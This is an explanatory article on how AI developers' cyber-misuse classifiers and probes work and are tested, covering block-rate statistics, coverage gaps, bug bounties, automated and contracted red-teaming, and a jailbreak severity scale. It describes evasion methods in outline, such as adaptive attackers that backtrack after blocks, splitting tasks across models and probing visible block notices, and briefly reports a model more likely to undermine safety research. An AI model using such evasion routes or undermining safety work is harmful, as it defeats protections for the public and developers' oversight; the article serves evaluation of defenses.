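Neither the Fable 5 nor the Fable 5.1 system card gives the formula, but the system for Sonnet 4.5 shows one way this can work. It multiplied the probe's z by 0.55 and the classifier's z by 0.45 and added the results. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the total is −0.25, or a score of 0.44. The probe alone would have given a high score, but the classifier brings it down to near the middle, and the threshold determines whether the request goes through.

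The system uses the probe again after a better classifier has read the text because the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a language-model classifier agreed less with each other than two language-model classifiers did, although all of them were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the language-model classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of language-model classifiers, which took more compute to run.

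To build the training data, Anthropic altered a collection of harmful cyber exchanges to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks from its own automated testers over several rounds. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by AI agents because it expects widespread abuse to take that form.

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. Before the launch, Anthropic invited the public to attack a copy of the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic could reuse the language-model classifier but had to train a new probe on the same data. It acknowledges that the safeguards in that contest were therefore similar but not identical to Fable 5's. A developer has to train a new probe for every new model, and if the new probe misses different attacks, earlier test results may not apply to it.

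The description of the first stage changed slightly in September. Fable 5's probe escalated traffic it flagged as suspicious, while Anthropic says Fable 5.1's probe escalates traffic it flags as "cyber related". This may only be a difference in wording. If the probe did change, it now sorts mainly by subject and leaves the classifier to judge harm. The classifier would then review more ordinary security work, which takes more compute, but the first stage should miss fewer attacks.

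Anthropic (2026) explained in Fable 5's system card that it had put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. Some of the early false positives therefore resulted from the schedule, and not necessarily from a limit of the design.

### Why long coding sessions are harder

A classifier usually has only one prompt and one answer to judge when a user asks a chatbot a question, but a coding agent may work for hours, reading files, running commands and reacting to the results. In the data that Alfano and colleagues used to train their probe for Beam, the typical conversation was about 18,600 tokens long and the longest was 221,000.

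Longer sessions create more chances for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless step in 10,000, a single question has a 0.01% chance of being wrongly blocked. Over a session of 1,000 steps, if the errors are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but a rate that seems negligible for one question can still be a nuisance over a day of programming. For this reason, Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of harmless sessions that get a flag anywhere, instead of the share of harmless steps.

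They also tested the probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from outside their own data, some as long as a million tokens. The probe flagged 0.56% of them at its looser setting and 0.09% at its stricter one, which are good results for such long sessions. General-purpose language models flagged even fewer, between 0% and 0.09% at the looser setting, but they classified each session as a whole and couldn't have stopped one halfway through.

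Sometimes, too, only part of a session is harmful. An agent might spend an hour fixing tests, spend two minutes copying a stolen database and then go back to the tests. If the developer labels the whole session harmful, the classifier may learn to treat fixing tests as suspicious. Alfano and colleagues avoided this by dividing each session into "chunks", each containing one request, action or explanation, and having a language model label each chunk separately. The model worked through a set of policy questions. If it was still unsure of an answer that could change the verdict, the chunk got no label.

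Training on these labels made the probe better at locating the harmful part of a session, which a company needs if it wants to stop an agent in the middle of a task. Probes trained on one label per session were better at detecting whether a session contained any harm, which may matter more to a company that reviews accounts afterwards.

In new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given the policy in its instructions, caught 72.7% of harmful chunks when set to the same false-positive target. The test probably overstates the accuracy of both, because it left out the unlabelled chunks, where the policy was hardest to apply. On isolated requests, the language models did better than the probe when false positives had to be rare. Results on isolated requests therefore don't show how well a classifier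 will handle an agent, or vice versa.

Both the probe and the language models also became less accurate as more text came before the chunk. Only 29 sessions were long enough to test beyond 128,000 tokens, and their content also differed from that of shorter sessions, so Alfano and colleagues don't attribute the whole decline to length.

### What happens after a flag

The Claude apps automatically switch a flagged Fable 5 request to an Opus model. In the Messages API, the standard way to connect software to Claude, developers have to arrange the fallback themselves, either by writing code that sends the request to another model or by asking Anthropic to make the switch on its own servers. If they do neither, Anthropic returns a refusal with a category that their software can read, and an agent running overnight may stop at the first flag. Some other Claude interfaces switch models and record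 the event in the session, and developers can't turn this off.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 doesn't guarantee an answer, because that model has its own, looser cyber safeguards. Fable 5.1 still used Opus 4.8 as its fallback in September, although Opus 5 had been out since July. Anthropic doesn't explain why in the system card, but Opus 5 is far better at writing exploits, so sending flagged requests to it would defeat much of the classifier's purpose.

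In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models Sol and Terra, activation classifiers detect signs that the model is about to write something harmful. In the higher-risk uses where OpenAI applies this system, a warning pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the answer continues, so a false alarm at the first stage causes only a short wait. After a block, people using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex can choose to retry the request on a less capable model.

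GPT-6 Astra also has a monitor that checks the model's own conduct. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it is meant to catch an agent that goes beyond what the user authorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the monitor may pause the task and ask the user to review the next action. In the API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor can interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A programmer whose agent has stopped may therefore have trouble telling whether the misuse safeguards or this monitor caused it.

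### Designs from OpenAI, Google and Reflection AI

OpenAI was already using two stages in 2025, at least for biology. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the first tier as a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. Their own first stage looked for jailbreak attempts instead. Sorting by topic should miss fewer harmful requests, because recognising biology is easier than recognising a disguised weapons question, but it also sends every biology homework question to the second stage, which uses more compute.

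OpenAI extended its strongest protections to cybersecurity in a general-purpose model in March 2026, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). By July, GPT-5.6 had the same two tiers for both subjects. If a topic classifier flags a message, a "safety reasoner" reads it. This is a specially trained language model that identifies which part of OpenAI's threat list a response falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. Some of the topic classifiers for Sol and Terra now read activations. Luna, the smallest of the three models, has only the older kind.

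Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI admits that this creates friction for harmless users. OpenAI reports recall but no false-positive rate, so the amount of friction is unknown. With Astra, OpenAI also widened the context it monitors for high-risk users, which should help it notice misuse that isn't visible in any single conversation.

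Google has also published a probe design, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The probe is a small classifier that reads activations from a layer in the middle of the model. If its score passes a threshold, the system can take a protective step instead of continuing the answer. Google reports that its probes performed better than language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Anthropic's researchers made a weaker claim for their linear probe, which performed almost as well as a small language model. The companies used different probes and tests, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

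Alfano and colleagues compared the probes that researchers at the four companies had described. The versions in the companies' products may differ.

| Developer | Calculation at each token | Use of earlier tokens | What one training label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weighted sum | Moving average of recent scores | One exchange |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Weighted average in which older tokens fade | One exchange |
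| Google | Small neural network | Highest weighted average over any stretch of text | A whole session |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Running summary, updated at every token | One request, action or explanation |

The running summary gives Reflection AI's probe a kind of memory, so a destructive request from an hour ago can still affect how it scores a harmless-looking command now. With a moving average, the influence of that request would soon fade. When trained on 10,000 labelled chunks, the probe did about as well as one without any memory. It did better than that probe at locating harm as the number of chunks grew towards a million, and it was still improving at that point.

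## What does "blocked in over 99% of cases" establish?

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the classifier that allowed Fable 5 to return to sale blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. This is the only accuracy figure Anthropic gave for the classifier. It is a recall rate for one way of getting past the safeguards, so it doesn't establish how often the classifier blocks other techniques or misuse overall.

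Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as a minor jailbreak. In the same post, it distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class. It expected people to find many more minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. The 99% figure therefore describes the fix for one jailbreak of the least serious kind.

The figure of over 99% covers the technique in Amazon's report, but the classifier may block other techniques too. Anthropic trained it to block the behaviour in the report, which someone could also get with a different technique. The classifier would block many of those attempts if it learned to recognise the behaviour, but few if it mostly learned the phrasing of Amazon's prompts. It could score over 99% on the reported technique in either case. To find out which it learned, a tester would need attempts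 that weren't used in training, which is how Sharma and colleagues tested their improved classifier in 2025. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether it had done the same.

According to Anthropic, several weaker models could do the same work, so even a successful block denied an attacker little in this case. The better reason to close the gap is that someone might have expanded it into something more dangerous.

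High recall is also easy to reach if false positives don't count. A system that blocked every request containing code would presumably have stopped Amazon's technique every time. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how many more. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 99% comes from better separating harmful requests from benign ones and how much comes from blocking more requests overall.

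### How many trials would it take?

Anthropic didn't say in the announcement how many attempts it ran, how varied they were, or who or what judged the results. It also didn't define a "case", which could be a prompt, a whole conversation or a piece of vulnerable code.

The number of attempts determines how much the figure can support. Suppose testers make n independent attempts and the classifier blocks them all. If its true block rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is pⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is above 99%, testers need a clean run long enough that a classifier with a rate of exactly 99% would rarely produce it. The usual standard for "rarely" is 5% of the time or less:

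- 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05
- n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.07

Supporting a block rate above 99% at 95% confidence takes 299 attempts with no misses. Blocking 100 out of 100 isn't enough, because a classifier that lets through 3% of attempts would do that about one time in twenty.

Each miss raises the number of attempts the testers need, to 473 with one miss and 773 with three. Anthropic's test probably had some misses, since the company added that "in a very small fraction of cases" the model may still provide some information.

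| Attempts blocked | Observed block rate | Lowest true rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 97.0% |
| 299 of 299 | 100% | 99.0% |
| 407 of 410 | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| 1,990 of 2,000 | 99.5% | 99.2% |

The third row is a real result, Fable 5's recall on the ExploitBench exploit-writing tasks. The observed rate is over 99%, but 410 attempts are too few to show that the true rate is also over 99%.

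All these sums assume independent attempts, and ExploitBench doesn't supply them. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes running the benchmark on 41 vulnerabilities, five times each in two different modes. Ten runs at the same vulnerability will tend to go the same way. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

Effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

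Here m is the number of runs per vulnerability, and ρ measures how closely those runs agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). If ρ were 0.5, the 410 runs would count as about 75 independent runs. If ρ were 1, they would count as 41, and blocking all 41 would only support a rate above 93%. The June figure has the same weakness if the testers ran a few wordings of Amazon's prompts many times.

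Grading can also change the result. Suppose a grader finds that 0.9% of attempts got through but overlooks one success in five. The true share is then about 1.1%, so the classifier blocks less than 99%. Anthropic says that whatever the model still provides isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Another grader might judge that differently, and the claim doesn't establish whether such an answer counts as a miss.

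Anthropic gives more detail about a test in the Fable 5.1 system card, which measures how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful prompts without its classifiers but with the standing instructions it gets on Claude.ai. It did so 99.53% of the time, plus or minus 0.08 percentage points. A margin that small requires thousands of graded responses, and it shows that the difference from Opus 5, at 98.54%, is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic could have published similar detail in June, such as "2,391 of 2,400 attempts, using 240 wordings kept out of training" (these numbers are invented). A count and a margin of error would hardly help an attacker, though Anthropic has good reason to keep the prompts themselves private.

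### A hundred attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 63% for 100 attempts, and it passes 50% at 69 attempts and 95% at 299. With a block rate of 99.9%, the chance over 100 attempts would be about 9.5%.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. A classifier usually gives the same prompt a similar score each time. In an extreme case, 1% of wordings always work and the rest never do. Someone who repeats one randomly chosen wording 100 times then has a 1% chance of success, while someone who tries 100 randomly chosen wordings has a 63% chance. In a milder case, half of all attackers have no chance and the other half have a 2% chance at every attempt. The average is still 1% per attempt, but only 43% of attackers would succeed within 100 attempts.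 With the average held at 1%, differences between attackers' chances always bring the figure below 63%.

A block rate measured on a fixed list of prompts doesn't account for attackers learning from failed attempts. Fable 5 notifies users when it blocks a request. This is fair to ordinary users, who would otherwise not know that a weaker model had answered them, but it also lets a patient attacker change one thing at a time and see whether the request is still blocked. After 50 such attempts, the next one may have a much better than 1% chance of getting through.

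Account bans limit how many attempts a person gets. If a company closed every account at its fifth blocked attempt, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of success per account and would need 20 accounts to get back to 63%. The main difficulty would then be obtaining accounts. But banning people this quickly would also shut out many innocent programmers.

Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse after the event. If its reviewers caught half of all successful attempts in time to prevent harm, the chance of at least one undetected success in 100 attempts would fall from 63% to 39%. This monitoring probably helps most against long operations. Someone who needs five separate answers, each with a 1% chance of getting through, will need about 500 attempts on average, which gives reviewers far more to find. It helps less when someone needs only one working exploit, because they can copy it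 immediately and still have it after their account is closed.

The 63% is therefore a useful corrective to the way "99%" sounds, but a poor forecast of what any particular attacker would achieve.

### Tests in which nobody hides the purpose

Anthropic also bases claims on tests with openly harmful requests. It reports that the classifiers on Fable 5.1 "consistently fire across all tested cyber capability evaluations", after which Opus 4.8 normally takes over. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and gives attackers nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 already offers, so it publishes no separate cyber results for Fable 5.1.

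One of these evaluations, ExploitGym, contains 869 real vulnerabilities in open-source applications, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The AI agent receives the vulnerable source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and must write an exploit that runs unauthorised code and reads a secret file. A cyber classifier that missed such a request would be nearly useless. The result still usefully suggests that the many would-be attackers who ask openly for what they want would end up with Opus 4.8. It doesn't show the same for those who disguise the task, which Anthropic tests separately.

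Nor does "no better than Opus 4.8" mean harmless, since Opus 4.8 wrote working exploits in 8.8% of trials on the Firefox test.

Recall on these tests also doesn't depend on how early a run is flagged. On ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards took 27 steps on average to raise a flag. The benchmark scores 16 stages of an attack, from reaching the flawed code to taking control of the program, and a run could pass some of them before it is blocked. The stage reached before the block would be a better measure of what an attacker gains than the share of runs flagged.

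Anthropic measures recall more directly with a set of harmful examples from its prohibited and high-risk categories. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" this test, meaning they reach the top of its scale. Anthropic combines the categories into one overall score, and its description of the test doesn't include the number of examples.

A saturated test can still reveal a large enough drop in recall. If it had 500 examples, a classifier whose recall had fallen to 99% would have less than a 1% chance of a perfect score. But the test would usually miss smaller changes. A classifier with 99.9% recall would get a perfect score 61% of the time, and one with 99.99% recall would get it 95% of the time, although the first misses ten times as many harmful requests. Once two classifiers both get perfect scores, the test can't show which is better, so Anthropic can't use it to show that the next version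 has improved.

Harder tests produce lower scores but are more informative. OpenAI's recall figures for GPT-5.6, 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, leave room to measure improvement. They don't show that its safeguards are weaker than Anthropic's, because the companies used different examples and policies. OpenAI's claim of a tenfold rise in blocked activity is harder to interpret, since the number of blocks would also rise if the system had become stricter with all users.

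One of Anthropic's own tests, on vulnerability finding, still shows a difference between its models. Sonnet 5's safeguards did not catch every forbidden search in compiled binaries. Anthropic also notes that Fable 5.1's small advantage over Opus 5 on this test is probably noise, a kind of caution missing from the June announcement.

A different problem is that Anthropic drew the examples from real traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, then had a language model grade them. Harmful requests that the probes missed can't enter the sample. Suppose the probes flag 90% of harmful requests, and the blocking system catches all of those but none of the rest. The test would show a recall of 100% when the true figure was 90%. The real bias is probably smaller, since the two systems won't miss all the same requests, but it makes the safeguards look better than they are. A random sample of all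 traffic would avoid this bias, but harmful requests are so rare that the graders would have to read an enormous number of harmless ones.

### Traffic that no classifier reads

Recall describes only the requests that reach a classifier. Protection also depends on coverage, the share of harmful requests that go through one at all:

Share of harmful requests blocked = coverage × recall

If 5% of harmful requests arrive by a route with no classifier, a classifier with 99% recall on the other routes blocks about 94% of the total. Raising its recall to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point, while extending the same classifier to the open route would add about five points. An attacker who knows about the open route will send every request through it, and the classifier will block none of them.

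Anthropic had a gap like this in its biological safeguards for eleven months. It disclosed this on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers its models pose. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the company first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and give feedback on their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

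The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which had switched off both blocking and logging on these platforms. Only the raw transcripts remained, so reviewers had no logs in which to notice the problem. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even what Anthropic calls "CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for the lower of two levels of danger, at which a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic conceded that, before April 2026, such a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

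Afterwards Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62 others. So few transcripts in so much traffic is fairly reassuring, but the count depends on Sonnet 5's recall. As Constantin describes it, the review also left out the model's replies, so it could easily have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer.

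The gap involved biological classifiers on models older than Fable 5, so it doesn't lower the 99% figure for the cyber classifier. But no recall test would have found it, because a recall test sends its examples straight to the classifier. Anthropic could have correctly reported perfect recall for its biological classifiers throughout those eleven months. To find the gap, someone would have had to try every route into the model, including the internal ones, with a request that should be blocked, and check that it was.

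### How much can outsiders check?

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines how far outsiders can confirm what Anthropic publishes. A team led by Michael Riegler at the Norwegian research institute compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but didn't test the models. The team reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or its own evaluation methods, and others need a large computing budget or a version of the model that the public can't use.

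Simula published the analysis while both models were offline, before Anthropic announced the 99% figure. The same objection applies more strongly to that figure. Repeating the test would require the prompts, the grading rules and the June version of the classifier, and Anthropic has changed its safeguards since.

Simula found similar limits in the OpenAI and Google cards. It credits Anthropic with saying more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model trains on the questions later used to test it. It also notes that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. A classifier would be contaminated if it trained on the jailbreak prompts later used to test it, which is one reason it matters whether Anthropic kept its June prompts separate.

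The analysis is more critical of how Anthropic presented its results. The system card includes a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Simula complains that Anthropic reported this and other declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Anthropic presented the 99% claim more clearly, because the sentence that gives the number also states its limit, which shows that it is not a general block rate.

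In practice, outsiders can check Fable 5's block rates mainly on harmless requests, by sending them and counting the blocks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 in June because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate reached 100% on ProgramBench, which Anthropic lists among its tests of how well a model handles long texts. An outsider can measure that rate with a public benchmark and an ordinary account, but measuring recall would require a large collection of harmful requests, an agreed way to grade the answers, and an account that stayed open long enough to send them all.

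## How is resistance to deliberate evasion measured?

A block rate on prepared prompts is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do, as two tests of Fable 5's launch safeguards show. In the first, an outside partner that Anthropic doesn't name sent the model harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of them. In the second, UK AISI testers attacked the same version and within a few hours found a jailbreak that got it to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws.

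The partner used public jailbreaks, which presumably resemble the classifiers' training data. A real attacker can try something new, learn from each failure, and needs only one prompt that works. Recall is an average over prompts that a tester picked in advance, so a classifier could block all of them and still have a gap that a skilled person finds within hours.

Developers therefore also measure how much work it takes to bypass the classifiers. Anthropic looks at the effort, expertise and number of attempts an attacker needs. It expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfect. In the launch post, Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. Its goal is to make the remaining ones take so much time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. A successful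 jailbreak after a week of expert work would be compatible with that goal if Anthropic detected it.

A test of how much effort it takes to evade safeguards needs tasks that the model could complete without them. Otherwise, a failed attack might only mean that the task was too hard. Anthropic wrote a series of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or developing ransomware, and set their difficulty so that the older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete them. Most of its tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards used these tasks.

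### The bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic ran one with Gray Swan, a company that hosts contests in attacking AI models. In the public contest, people attacked the copy of the safeguards on Opus 4.8. In a smaller private contest, vetted participants attacked Fable 5 itself.

By 5 June the public contest had received about 100,000 attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Two attempts each succeeded on only one task, a simpler one with more legitimate uses. The private contest received 2,000 submissions and none succeeded. It was so hard that Anthropic began paying participants by the hour to keep them interested.

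The launch post describes the bounty as "over 1,000 hours of testing". The system card gives a less definite figure, "on the order of 1,000 hours", estimated from the number of attempts. That works out to an average of 36 seconds per attempt, so many were presumably quick variations rather than serious efforts at a long task.

A clean record over 1,000 hours also leaves room for a fairly high rate of discovery. If contestants find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

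- e^(−rT) = 0.05
- r = 3.0 ÷ T

For 1,000 hours, r is 0.003 per hour, or one universal jailbreak in about 330 hours. Ten people working full time would work that many hours in less than a week. The true rate may be far lower, but the bounty results alone can't establish that. The calculation also assumes that everyone's hours are equally productive, while the UK AISI's quick progress suggests that experts need far fewer hours than the average contestant.

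Anthropic lists several limits of the contest. Contestants had no direct programming access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Real attackers can do both, so the contest probably made the safeguards look stronger than they are. Other rules helped contestants, who could write the model's standing instructions and use other AI models, as long as the model under test did all the key intellectual work.

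### An automated attacker

Anthropic's internal test removes the two main restrictions of the bounty. The attacker is a language model, a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training. In each run, it tries to get the guarded model to complete one short task. The attacker learns when the safeguards have blocked it and can go back to an earlier point or start again. It may call the guarded model up to 400 times.

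Before Fable 5's launch, the attacker completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 with its usual safeguards. SC Media reports 56.6% for Opus 4.8 and 5.4% for Fable 5. Because the attacker and the tasks were the same for each model, the fall from 56.6% to 5.4% is the clearest published evidence that the new classifiers are better at resisting an attacker who adapts.

Anthropic doesn't regard the remaining 5% as a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. According to the launch post, some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. That is reasonable, but results on easy tasks are limited evidence about hard ones. A longer attack gives the classifiers more chances to detect it, but it also gives the attacker more reason to make 4,000 calls instead of 400. A result for one number of calls can't show how fast the success rate would rise with more.

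A program checks at the end of each run whether the attacker reached its goal. In a ransomware task, for example, it checks whether the victim's files are encrypted and whether only the attacker holds the key. Graders therefore don't have to judge whether an answer was detailed enough to help a criminal, which makes tests with written answers so hard to grade. However, a run scores zero if the attacker gets nine-tenths of the way, even though a competent criminal could finish the job by hand.

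Another difficulty is that the attacking model can do most of these tasks alone. If it does, the run passes the program's check without showing any weakness in the safeguards. Anthropic uses another language model to look for runs that reached the goal by cheating, which presumably catches some of these runs.

Anthropic revised the test for Fable 5.1. It tightened the isolated environment where the attacks run, dropped two tasks that no longer worked there and added seven. The suite now covers ransomware, large-scale data theft, exploitation of known flaws, remote control of infected machines and programs that copy themselves. Anthropic settled on eight runs per model to reduce the margin of error. Since the tasks had changed, it retested Fable 5 instead of reusing the June figure, and found the two models about equally robust. That is a good result for Fable 5.1, because its classifiers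 allow more ordinary security work than Fable 5's did.

### Contracted testers

Anthropic also pays specialist firms to attack its safeguards by hand. Most of the firms testing Fable 5's safeguards attacked the Opus 4.8 copy. Trajectory Labs got that copy to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox, one of the harder tasks. The firm had developed its approach on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five more days to make it work on the launch version. It spent roughly another five days using a published automated method to look for a universal jailbreak. It didn't find one, but it got some answers to single questions. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware written and failed. ALICE found that the safeguards were inconsistent on borderline requests but couldn't complete any of the tasks.

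In the launch post, Anthropic says it had "not yet seen successful jailbreaks on our production system" for more complex and realistic tasks. Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit doesn't strictly contradict this, because the firm attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. But the safeguards were very similar, and the launch post doesn't mention that anyone had bypassed them on such a task. Five days is also close to the "several days" that Anthropic expected its classifiers to hold.

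Three firms tested Fable 5.1 itself before its release on 1 September, as Anthropic reports in that model's system card.

| Firm | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | 11 possible breaks on four tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan, code test | Automated attacker, 24 files with a known flaw | Flaws identified, no working exploit |
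| Gray Swan, question test | Automated attacker, 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on 2 dual-use questions |

Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs sent almost the same number of requests, yet one reported 11 possible breaks and the other none. The number of requests is evidently a weak measure of how hard anyone tested. The testers' skill, the time they spend on each task, and what they choose to report probably matter more.

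Gray Swan designed its own tasks, so its results are a useful check on Anthropic's choice of targets. It trained its automated attacker partly on techniques people had used in its public contests, which should make the attacker more realistic than a list of old prompts. The attacker failed on all 100 harmful questions, which is encouraging, though this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

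None of this testing was fully independent. Anthropic chose the firms, and Gray Swan also runs Anthropic's bug bounty. A firm that wants more work has some reason not to embarrass its client, although its reputation also depends on finding weaknesses. Anthropic published the 11 possible breaks, which suggests that unfavorable results can still become public under this arrangement.

Such results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The new model needs its own probe, so the results for Fable 5.1 are only indirect evidence about the current safeguards.

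The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that the UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra with new safeguards, so the six-hour figure can't be assumed to apply to either. It also can't be compared with the time spent on Fable 5, because the UK AISI had to adapt its methods for that test and warned against such comparisons.

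### Eleven breaks or none?

Trajectory Labs had to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. After reading the transcripts of the 11 possible breaks, Anthropic concluded that its policy permits every answer Fable 5.1 had given. In one session the model had found and patched a flaw, and in the other ten each piece of help it had given was defensive or educational on its own.

Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only because the testers also used a second, less capable model, which supplied the decisive steps. The Log4Shell session came closest to defeating the safeguards, since Fable 5.1 wrote and ran some of the code itself. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the real objective.

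The number of breaks therefore depends on the definition:

| What counts as a break | Breaks | Hours of testing per break |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that Trajectory Labs reported | 11 | 6.7 |
| A session that ended with a working exploit | 4 | 18.5 |
| A working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone | 0 | At least 25, at 95% confidence |
| An answer that Anthropic's policy forbids | 0 | At least 25, at 95% confidence |

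If the right number is 11, a skilled tester finds something worth reporting about once per working day, and the safeguards slow attackers down without stopping them. If it is four, a working week produces about two exploits for already public flaws. That would be a slow and expensive way to get them, because each success took a lot of manual work and applied only to its own task.

If no answer broke the policy, the classifier made no mistakes in these sessions, and better training wouldn't have changed the outcome. Anthropic could prevent such sessions only by forbidding more, which would block more students and defenders, or by detecting when requests that look harmless separately are connected. It does the second mainly through later monitoring, which this test didn't cover.

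There is a good case for Anthropic's count. If explaining a type of flaw counted as a break whenever someone later used the explanation to build an exploit, security textbooks would count as breaks too. The bounty similarly required the model to do all the key intellectual work. Fable 5.1 hadn't done so for any of the four exploits, so none would have won a prize.

But the system card defines jailbreaks broadly enough to include "multi-agent pipelines", in which several AI systems work together. On a natural reading, that covers an attack that uses Fable 5.1 for some parts and a weaker model for the rest. An attacker would care much more about whether the combination works than about which model was responsible.

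The dispute is mostly about whether Fable 5.1 added anything. Anthropic writes that it expects less capable models "to produce comparable results when unaided". If they can, an attacker gained nothing from Fable 5.1 and the four sessions hardly matter. This is only an expectation, but it would be easy to test. The same testers could attempt the same four tasks with the weaker model alone, for the same number of hours. If they failed, that would favor counting all four sessions.

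Anthropic also wrote the policy, hired the testers and judged their findings, and the card includes no reply from Trajectory Labs. The judgement may still be right, but outsiders can't check it without the transcripts.

A jailbreak claim from outside the company had the same problem in June. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic examined the examples and replied that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. According to SecurityWeek, the company also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards. That review could find only content that Anthropic's own monitoring recognises as dangerous.

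Anthropic judged these cases by different standards. It dismissed the hacker's claim because the answers gave attackers no meaningful help, and Trajectory Labs' findings because the policy allowed the answers. The bypass that Amazon reported did get past a block, but Anthropic called it a "borderline case" that exposed no ability unique to the model. Each judgement is defensible, but a company that can choose its standard after seeing the evidence will rarely have to report a serious break.

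### The draft severity scale

In July Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale for rating such findings. Anthropic intended it to help developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing were working with Anthropic to turn it into an industry standard.

Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

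| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | It adds nothing | It produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into a working attack? | A lot of effort and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
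| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first axis concerns hacking skill, and the third concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that helps only novice hackers could still require great skill at prompting.

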